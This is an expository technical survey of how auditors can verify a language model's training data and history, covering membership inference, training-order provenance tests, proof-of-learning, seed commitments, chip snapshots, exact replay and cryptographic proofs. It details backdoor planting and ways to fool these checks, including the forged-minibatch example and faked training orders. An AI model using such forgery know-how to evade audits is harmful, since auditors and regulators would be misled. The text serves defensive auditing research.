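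Correctly naming a network's training data does not prove that a model read it from the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10 for the networks trained on that dataset, but it gave the same answer for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network so that it no longer worked, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10. Claude could have guessed this without using the weight values, because a network that takes small colour images and has ten outputs fits CIFAR-10.

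Claude did recover one piece of training history in Ahmed's tests. It used the running averages that batch normalisation keeps to work out that training had stopped after about three updates. In PyTorch, the software Ahmed used, these averages start at known values, and each update keeps 90% of the old value by default. About 73% of the starting value therefore remains after three updates, but nothing measurable would remain after a few hundred. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, so they show what kinds of mistakes to expect from Claude but not how often it makes them.

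### Testing for a particular document

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a document the auditor already has, so the auditor doesn't need to search through every possible dataset. The usual method is to check whether the model gives the document a higher probability than expected from a model that did not train on it. Some documents are easy to predict anyway, so the auditor needs a baseline, such as the probability from a similar model trained without the document.

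The tests of SWE-bench Verified succeeded because some models could reproduce distinctive pieces of code. An ordinary document that a model saw once among billions of others usually has little effect on the model, and current tests can't reliably determine whether it was in the training data. Suppose a test flags 15% of documents that were in the training data and 10% of documents that weren't. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a document was in the data, a flag raises the probability only to 60%.

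The same weak test can be useful for a large collection. With 1,000 documents from one publisher, the auditor would expect about 150 flags if the model had trained on them and about 100 if it hadn't. If the documents are independent, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The auditor must know the false positive rate for comparable documents, here 10%, though, and a publisher's old articles may differ from its new ones in ways unrelated to training.

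If a membership test fails to detect a document, that is weak evidence that the document was absent from the training data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test that trains a model with reinforcement learning to reconstruct a candidate text, instead of only measuring the probability the model gives it. The test did consistently better than passive tests on data from every stage of training, which suggests that the weights contain more information about the data than earlier tests could detect. Relearning experiments led to a similar conclusion, since a few steps of fine-tuning brought out facts that ordinary questions had missed.

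### When a model learned something

Ger and Barak's simulated networks kept a trace of which task they had learned first. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that language models also keep traces of when they learned something. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights in six stages, each teaching it facts about a different group of famous people. They replaced every person's name with a random string of letters so that the model couldn't rely on facts from its earlier training.

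After all six stages, the researchers asked the model what each invented name meant and recorded its internal signals. They trained probes on these signals to distinguish names learned in the first stage from those learned in the last. The probes were right about 90% of the time on names they had not been trained on. When the researchers averaged the signals for each stage and plotted the six averages along a suitable direction, the averages appeared in the order of training.

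The researchers then trained the model on all six datasets mixed together, for 30 more passes through the data. This training didn't reward the model for keeping the stages apart, but the probes were still correct about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a model trained on mixed data from the start, the probes did no better than guessing.

An auditor could easily misread this trace as a date. When the researchers trained the model again on an early dataset, that dataset moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Training on one dataset for 15 passes instead of five also moved it in that direction. The model may therefore have learned a dataset near the recent end late, or trained on it more. The trace was also much weaker for individual training examples. Probes identified the stage in which a particular question had appeared only about 60% of the time, and even this signal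 disappeared after mixed training.

The researchers needed names whose stage they already knew to train the probes, and an auditor would similarly need part of the training record to recover more of it. But the direction from early to late was roughly the same in four separate runs with different data, so an auditor without that record might be able to find that direction by fine-tuning a copy of the model in stages. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that this could reveal something about the order of the pre-training data, but they haven't tested it.

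### Whether one model came from another

A fine-tuned model can inherit a backdoor from its base model, so an auditor may want to know which base model a developer used. Comparing two models' answers is not a reliable way to find out. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own fine-tuned version.

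One proposed test for whether a model was built from another developer's weights uses the order of the original training data. Language models memorize later training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so a model built from those weights should also tend to give higher probabilities to documents that came late in the original training run.

To carry out the test, the original developer takes a random sample of its training documents and notes each document's position in the run, $t_i$. It obtains the probability that the suspect model gives each document, $P_S(x_i)$, and divides it by the probability from an unrelated reference model, $P_R(x_i)$, to allow for documents that are easy to predict. The test statistic is

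$$\phi = \rho\left( \log \frac{P_S(x_i)}{P_R(x_i)},\; t_i \right)$$

where $\rho$ is the *rank correlation*. It is 1 if ranking the documents by probability puts them in exactly the order of training, −1 if it reverses that order, and close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

The developer then calculates a *p-value*, the probability that an unrelated model would produce a correlation at least this high by chance. Suppose the sample has four documents, and the suspect model's ranking matches the training order exactly. If the developer shuffled its data at random and the suspect model has no connection with that run, all 24 possible orders of the four documents were equally likely, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 4%. For a perfect match with ten documents, it would be about one in 3.6 million.

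This calculation is exact and needs no assumptions about what the documents contain or how the suspect model works. It remains valid even if the suspect model was trained on the same documents, as long as its developer shuffled them independently. The test can therefore distinguish a model that came from a particular training run from one that was only trained on the same data.

Real models don't rank documents perfectly. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a large sample. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 documents gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is not statistically significant. A sample of a million gives about $10^{-23}$.

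They tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was around $10^{-8}$ or lower in all but six cases. Suppose somebody discovers a backdoor in a widely used base model and has to check 10,000 public models for descent from it. At a threshold of $10^{-8}$, the test would be very unlikely to identify even one unrelated model as a descendant.

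A high p-value doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. Three of the models fine-tuned from small Pythia models had p-values between 0.03 and 0.64. All three had become much worse at predicting the original training text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 instead of about 3, so heavy fine-tuning had probably erased the trace too. But an OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data, with a p-value below $10^{-10}$, after training on another 544 billion tokens.

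The test can also expose a mistake in a training record. Researchers often use pythia-2.8b-deduped to study training, and its documentation says it was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the model against the order of that dataset, the p-value was 0.91. Against the order of the ordinary dataset, it was about $10^{-60}$. The documentation is therefore almost certainly wrong. They could not have found the error from the weights and documentation alone, but the developers had also published the exact order of both datasets.

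The test needs only probabilities from the suspect model, and it still works if the auditor must estimate them from the model's text output. The task is harder if the auditor has only text that somebody may have produced with the model. One version of the test looks for short phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the training run several times with the data in a new order. This version checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the models from the repeated runs.

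### Comparing the weights directly

An auditor who has both models' weights can test for ancestry without any training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues mention such tests but don't use them, because their method is for cases where the suspect model's weights are secret.

One way to test whether two models are related uses the order of the hidden units in a layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If two networks started from independent random weights, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than unit 300. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model's unit 17 will still resemble its base model's unit 17. If units match by position across a layer of thousands, that is very strong evidence that the models are related. Someone who wants to hide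 the relationship can shuffle the units, so a robust test has to match similar units first and then check whether the matches agree in some other way.

| | Training-order test | Comparison of weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs from the suspect model | Probabilities or text output | All the weights |
| What the auditor needs from the original model | Some training documents and their order | All the weights |
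| What a positive result shows | The suspect model depends on that training run | The two models are related |

The training-order test can also show which model came first. Suppose a developer takes another company's model and continues to train it on freshly shuffled data. The two sets of weights will be similar, but that doesn't show who copied whom. The original model can't contain a trace of a shuffle that happened after it was finished, so if only one model's probabilities correlate with the new order, that model must be the copy.

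### The record as a key

The model contains a trace of its training order, but nobody could reconstruct the order from it. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the top of the usual range, guessing from a document's probability whether it came in the first or second half of training would be right only about 53% of the time. But someone who already has a proposed order can check it with near certainty by adding up the tiny effects in a million documents. The training record therefore makes information already in the weights usable, much as a backdoor key lets its holder demonstrate a weakness that nobody else could find.

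Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to keep its data private could disclose only part of the order of its training data, such as the relative positions of the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders could then run the test on those articles, whose text is already public.

But the p-value is exact only if the order is genuine. A dishonest developer could collect a million public documents, rank them by the probability that a competitor's model assigns them, and present that ranking as the order of its own training data. The correlation would be almost perfect, even if the developer had never trained a model. To convince an outsider, the developer would need evidence that it fixed the order before the competitor's model existed.

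## Proving that a claimed training history is true

A training record is much less useful if it might be false. In the earlier supplier example, a model that had passed its test had a 9.6% chance of containing a backdoor, or 1.9% if the record showed that the supplier had trained it in-house. If the supplier passes off 80% of the contractor's models as its own, whether or not they have backdoors, a record of in-house training lowers the chance only to 8.8%.

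A developer can prove that it hasn't changed a record since a certain date by publishing the record's *hash* on that date. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same one. A developer that publishes the hash of its data order in January can't substitute another order in June without detection. But the hash doesn't show that the developer trained a model on that data.

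A buyer may want evidence that the claimed training took place, that it used the listed data, or that it used no other data. The last is the hardest to show, and it matters most to a buyer worried about backdoors, since 250 extra documents can be enough to plant one.

### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a check for two situations. The owner of a stolen model may need to show that it did the training, and a company that pays others to do part of a training run may want to check their work. While training as usual, the trainer logs:

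- the weights after every $k$ steps
- which examples went into each step
- a hash of those examples
- the learning rate and other settings

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. The verifier then does the following:

1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
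2. Measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and select the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. For each selected move, load the earlier checkpoint, check the hashes of the data and repeat the $k$ steps.
4. Compare the result, $W'_{t+k}$, with the checkpoint in the log, $W_{t+k}$. Accept the move if the distance between them is within a tolerance $\delta$:

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

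Without the first check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. The test detects training very early. Jia and colleagues tried it on two image classifiers, and at least one layer failed after an average of seven updates in the first and one in the second, when the models were barely better than guessing.

The verifier can check each segment of training separately if the log contains the whole training state, including any running averages the optimiser keeps. Checking the largest changes in the weights first saves work, because honest updates are usually small and someone who invents checkpoints may need a large jump to reach the final weights.

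The tolerance is necessary because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, and different chips combine them in different orders, so their totals can differ.

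These differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues compared them with the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. When they repeated a single step of a small classifier's training, the difference was about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and batches, it was about 96%. Software settings that reduce randomness brought this down to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. A verifier therefore has to repeat short segments, with a tolerance larger than the rounding noise and much smaller than the distance between independently trained models.

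### Why false logs can pass

Later work showed that a forger can do less computation than an honest trainer, contrary to what Jia and colleagues had argued. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes false logs that passed the check and took a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries had needed.

One weakness is that the verifier must tolerate some error in each segment, and these errors can add up. In a model with one weight, a verifier who accepts an error of 0.05 per segment could accept a total error of 5 over 100 segments. A smaller tolerance would allow forgers less error, but the verifier might also reject honest trainers who used different hardware. Nobody has a precise enough model of the noise to choose the best value.

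A forger who knows that the verifier checks only the largest weight changes can influence which changes those are. Checking segments at random makes this harder, but the verifier may still miss a few false segments among many genuine ones.

The deeper problem is that the forger already has the final weights, and nobody has proved that finding a plausible path to known weights must take as much computation as training a model without knowing its final weights in advance. Fang and colleagues conclude that no provably robust version of the check is possible without a better understanding of how training works. When they wrote, this gap had not yet led to practical attacks, and the attacks they carried out exploited the check's tolerance instead.

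Even a robust version of proof-of-learning would establish less than a safety auditor needs to know. Jia and colleagues wanted forging a proof to take at least as much computation as the original training, but a developer hiding a dangerous dataset might be willing to use twice that much.

### The same weights with and without an example

A dishonest developer can also keep the true weights in the log and change only the data. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They imagine a company that must show it retrained its model without one person's data. The company tries to replace every logged minibatch that contains the data with one that doesn't but has the same average gradient. It then presents the edited log as evidence of retraining, although the model hasn't changed.

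Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of its two inputs. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error multiplied by the inputs. A patient asks the developer to remove the second example in this table.

| Minibatch | Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | (−2, 0) |
| Original | (0, 1), the patient's | 5 | 1 | (0, −4) |
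| Forged | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | (−1, −1) |
| Forged | (1, 3) | 5 | 4 | (−1, −3) |

Both minibatches have an average gradient of (−1, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, either one moves the weights to (1.1, 1.2), so a verifier who repeats the step with the forged data gets exactly the weights in the log.

Thudi and colleagues use this possibility to criticise definitions of unlearning. Many researchers count a model as having unlearned an example if training without the example could have produced the model's weights. If the same weights can arise with and without the example, a model that was trained on it may meet this definition before any unlearning has been done. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not the weights. A company can claim only that it ran a suitable algorithm, and it needs to give auditors evidence that it did.

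Almost any weights may be possible without the example, so unlearning could instead be defined by how probable the weights are without it. Some definitions do require unlearning to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. But those probabilities are properties of the procedure that produces the models, so these definitions still depend on more than the final weights.

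A better reply is that the argument matters only for some purposes. If a patient has withdrawn consent, it matters whether the developer used their record. Training history doesn't matter when the concern is dangerous knowledge, because two models with the same weights are equally dangerous.

Forging can also fail, for example when the patient's example is the only one in the dataset whose second input isn't zero. Every other example then has a gradient of zero for the second weight, so no substitute can move that weight as the patient's example did. In general, exact forging requires another combination of the available examples whose average gradient matches the original in every weight. If the gradients of all the examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, no other combination matches.

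A forger who invents new training examples may still fail to produce the update he needs. Fang and colleagues discuss a similar attack on a small image classifier with 270,000 weights. Each picture is only 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a forger who adjusts a picture can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. Neither they nor the attack's inventors got it to work. Thudi and colleagues did forge updates for standard models and datasets, but they allowed a small error at each step. Forging is therefore much easier when the verifier has to tolerate noise.

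A developer could also use a forged log to contest a claim about its training data. Suppose a publisher has statistical evidence that a model trained on its articles, and the developer produces a log that contains none of them and passes every check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that other researchers have shown on small networks that forged logs can support false denials of this kind. The log shows that the weights could have arisen without the articles. If the developer could have produced an equally convincing log after training on them, the log shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the developer did so.

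### Making the data determine the random numbers

Forgers choose their data after seeing the weights. Choi and colleagues try to prevent this by making the random seed depend on the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

The trainer hashes every training example, joins the hashes, appends a number it chooses, and hashes the result to produce a seed. A public random-number generator turns this seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer must therefore settle on the dataset before the first training step.

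If a forger later replaces one example, the seed changes completely, and so do the starting weights and the order of the examples. The log then doesn't match the new dataset, even if the replacement has exactly the right gradient. The only known way to find a dataset that does match is by guessing.

The same rule would help against the backdoors that Goldwasser et al. and Bogdanov et al. planted through random numbers. The trainer can still choose any of the about 4.3 billion values of the 32-bit $s_{\text{rand}}$, and can get more seeds by making trivial changes to the data. But each seed gives only another draw from the public generator, so the trainer can't build a secret pattern into the starting weights.

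The verifier still has to check that the trainer really used the data in this order. Repeating every step would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues use a cheaper test based on temporary overfitting. Just after a model has trained on some text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \frac{1}{|D_v|}\sum_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

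where $L$ is the loss, $d$ is a training example and $D_v$ is a set of examples kept out of training. If the average loss on unseen text is 3.20 and the loss on the example is 3.15, $M$ is 0.05.

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, $M$ for the data from each segment was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then gradually declined. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models of up to a billion weights, and was clearer in the larger ones. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

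The verifier can also estimate how much of the listed data the trainer skipped. It measures how much $M$ rose for each listed example during the segment, then counts the examples whose rise would fall in the lowest 10% for unseen text. If the trainer skipped everything on the list, about 10% of the examples should be counted. If only 2% are, the trainer can have skipped at most about 20% of the list. A high count doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to retrain.

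These tests caught two kinds of invented history. One joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. The other filled the gap between the runs with averages of two real checkpoints. The error on unseen text then changed smoothly, but the checkpoints lacked the expected memorization of recent data. The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training when they use 1% of the examples, not counting any segments that the verifier retrains.

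Extra data are harder to catch because the verifier can't test a model's memory of examples that aren't on the list. Retraining a segment did reveal when 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% of a different kind, had been added, but the verifier has to choose the right segment. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect small additions such as backdoors. For example, 250 poisoned documents hidden in one of Pythia's thousand-step segments would make up about 0.02% of that segment if each filled one training sequence.

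The method also requires the trainer to know the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during training, so there is no complete dataset to hash at the start. Choi and colleagues can't rule out forged histories in this case. OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally trained on chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

### Weight snapshots on chips

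A developer with an accurate record of one training run may have carried out another that it didn't disclose. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes detecting large undeclared runs through the chips used for training. The aim is to let governments check compliance with rules on AI training, including compliance by other governments.

In this design, *firmware* (software built into the chip) stops each chip briefly at random times and copies the part of the model's weights held in that chip's memory. The trainer stores the copy. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy and either keeps the hash where only firmware can write or sends a signed version to a trusted server. The times have to be random because a trainer who knew them could load harmless weights just before each copy.

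An inspector later reads the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each one, the trainer must supply a training record that leads to the stored weights. The two sides check the record on a separate set of offline computers that both trust, so the inspector doesn't need to see the data.

Suppose a company secretly uses 1% of its chips for a month, and each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. About 95% of the chips involved will have at least one snapshot, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.95% chance of revealing the run. An inspector has to examine about 240 chips to have a 90% chance of finding one that does. Shavit estimates that detecting every run of about $10^{25}$ calculations among ten million chips worldwide would take roughly 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

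Much of this remains unsolved. A snapshot shows only that certain weights were on a certain chip, so a trainer who can forge a record leading to those weights can still lie about the data. Shavit leaves open how to check such records securely. The inspector has an advantage in that the trainer must hand over the record without knowing all the tests the inspector will run, whereas the forgers in Fang and colleagues' study knew the rules in advance.

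The system also can't cover chips that lack the necessary security features, and Shavit doesn't intend it for small training runs. Someone could fine-tune a finished model on a few ordinary computers to plant a backdoor or remove its safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of on-chip logging as medium and gives a timescale of one to five years.

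### Exact replay

A verifier would need no tolerance if training gave exactly the same numbers on every machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained this way on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn's software adds numbers in a fixed order, rounds in the same places on every type of chip, and calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. The order of the data doesn't depend on how many machines take part.

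Gensyn released the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Gensyn says anyone can repeat a step on a single consumer device and get exactly the same result. Even one extra document in that step would almost certainly change the hash. A forger would need substitute data that produced exactly the same update, although rounding could still hide very small differences.

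This precision slows training. On 48 graphics chips, Gensyn's software processed 217,500 tokens per second, while ordinary optimised software processed 1,136,000, about five times as many. Calculating a hash after every step cut Gensyn's speed further, to 169,400. Donaghy and colleagues say that this slowdown and limited resources are why they trained their model on only about a tenth as many tokens as a comparable Olmo model. Their model also does worse on benchmarks. These are the company's own figures, and the library that makes the arithmetic reproducible is proprietary.

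No single person is likely to repeat the whole run, so Gensyn wants many auditors to share the work. Together they would need to check most of the steps, because a few false ones could be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' Pythia model learned one from about four poisoned batches. If four of OPEN-1B's roughly 85,000 steps were false, auditors who checked 1,000 at random would have only a 4.6% chance of finding any of them. For a 99% chance, they would have to check about two-thirds of the steps.

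Other recent proposals accept some noise to make verification less demanding. *OVIG* (2026) calls exact replay difficult to deploy in optimised training systems, and instead compares gradients with a tolerance based on observed variation. *SciCheck* (2026) replays short stretches of training and tests whether the run looks like a genuine result of the declared procedure. These methods should be easier to adopt, but a tolerance again leaves room for small undeclared changes.

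### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A trainer could commit to a dataset and starting weights, then prove that every update followed from them. The verifier wouldn't have to repeat the training or see the data. The proof would also rule out undeclared data in the run it covers, because extra examples would change the computation.

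The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as Pythia's would take about four years, even for this much smaller network. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques, and *OVIG* also describes current proof systems as resource-intensive and difficult to use at scale.

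Fine-tuning is easier to prove than pre-training because it usually involves far fewer steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a system whose proofs refer to a committed dataset, the starting weights and the seed used to select examples. These proofs don't cover the training that produced the starting weights, so the model could still contain a backdoor from pre-training.

Liang and colleagues' own system is much faster because, despite its name, it proves the finished model's test score, not its training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets. For the parts of the computation they measured, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The developer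 can't adjust the model after seeing the questions, but if the questions come from a public test, the model may already have been trained on the answers.

A cryptographic proof covers only what its statement includes. To rule out backdoors planted through the choice of random numbers used in training, it would have to show where those numbers came from, for instance by proving that they were generated from a seed derived from the data.

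### What each method can establish

The table compares the methods, assuming that the trainer may be dishonest.

| Method | Someone did the training | The listed data went in | Nothing else went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | Some evidence, but cheap forgeries exist | Not reliably, because of forging | No |
| Seed derived from the data, with memory tests | Good evidence | Good evidence for most of the data | Detects only large additions |
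| Chip snapshots | Yes, on monitored chips | Depends on how well inspectors can check the record | Can expose large undeclared runs on monitored chips |
| Exact replay | Yes, for the steps checked | Yes, for the steps checked | Yes, if auditors check every step |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the run it covers |
| Cryptographic proof of a test score | No | No | No |

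Even exact replay and complete cryptographic proofs start from existing data and weights. They don't cover the training of a teacher model that wrote the data or a base model that the developer fine-tuned, unless those models have their own proofs.

Honest developers, too, would find it harder to get long chains of such proofs accepted. In Jia and colleagues' analysis, the chance that a verifier accepts a whole chain is the product of the chances that it accepts each link. If each honest record has a 95% chance of passing, a chain of eight has only a 66% chance. Adhikesaven and colleagues found chains of that length behind some of the recent open models they traced.
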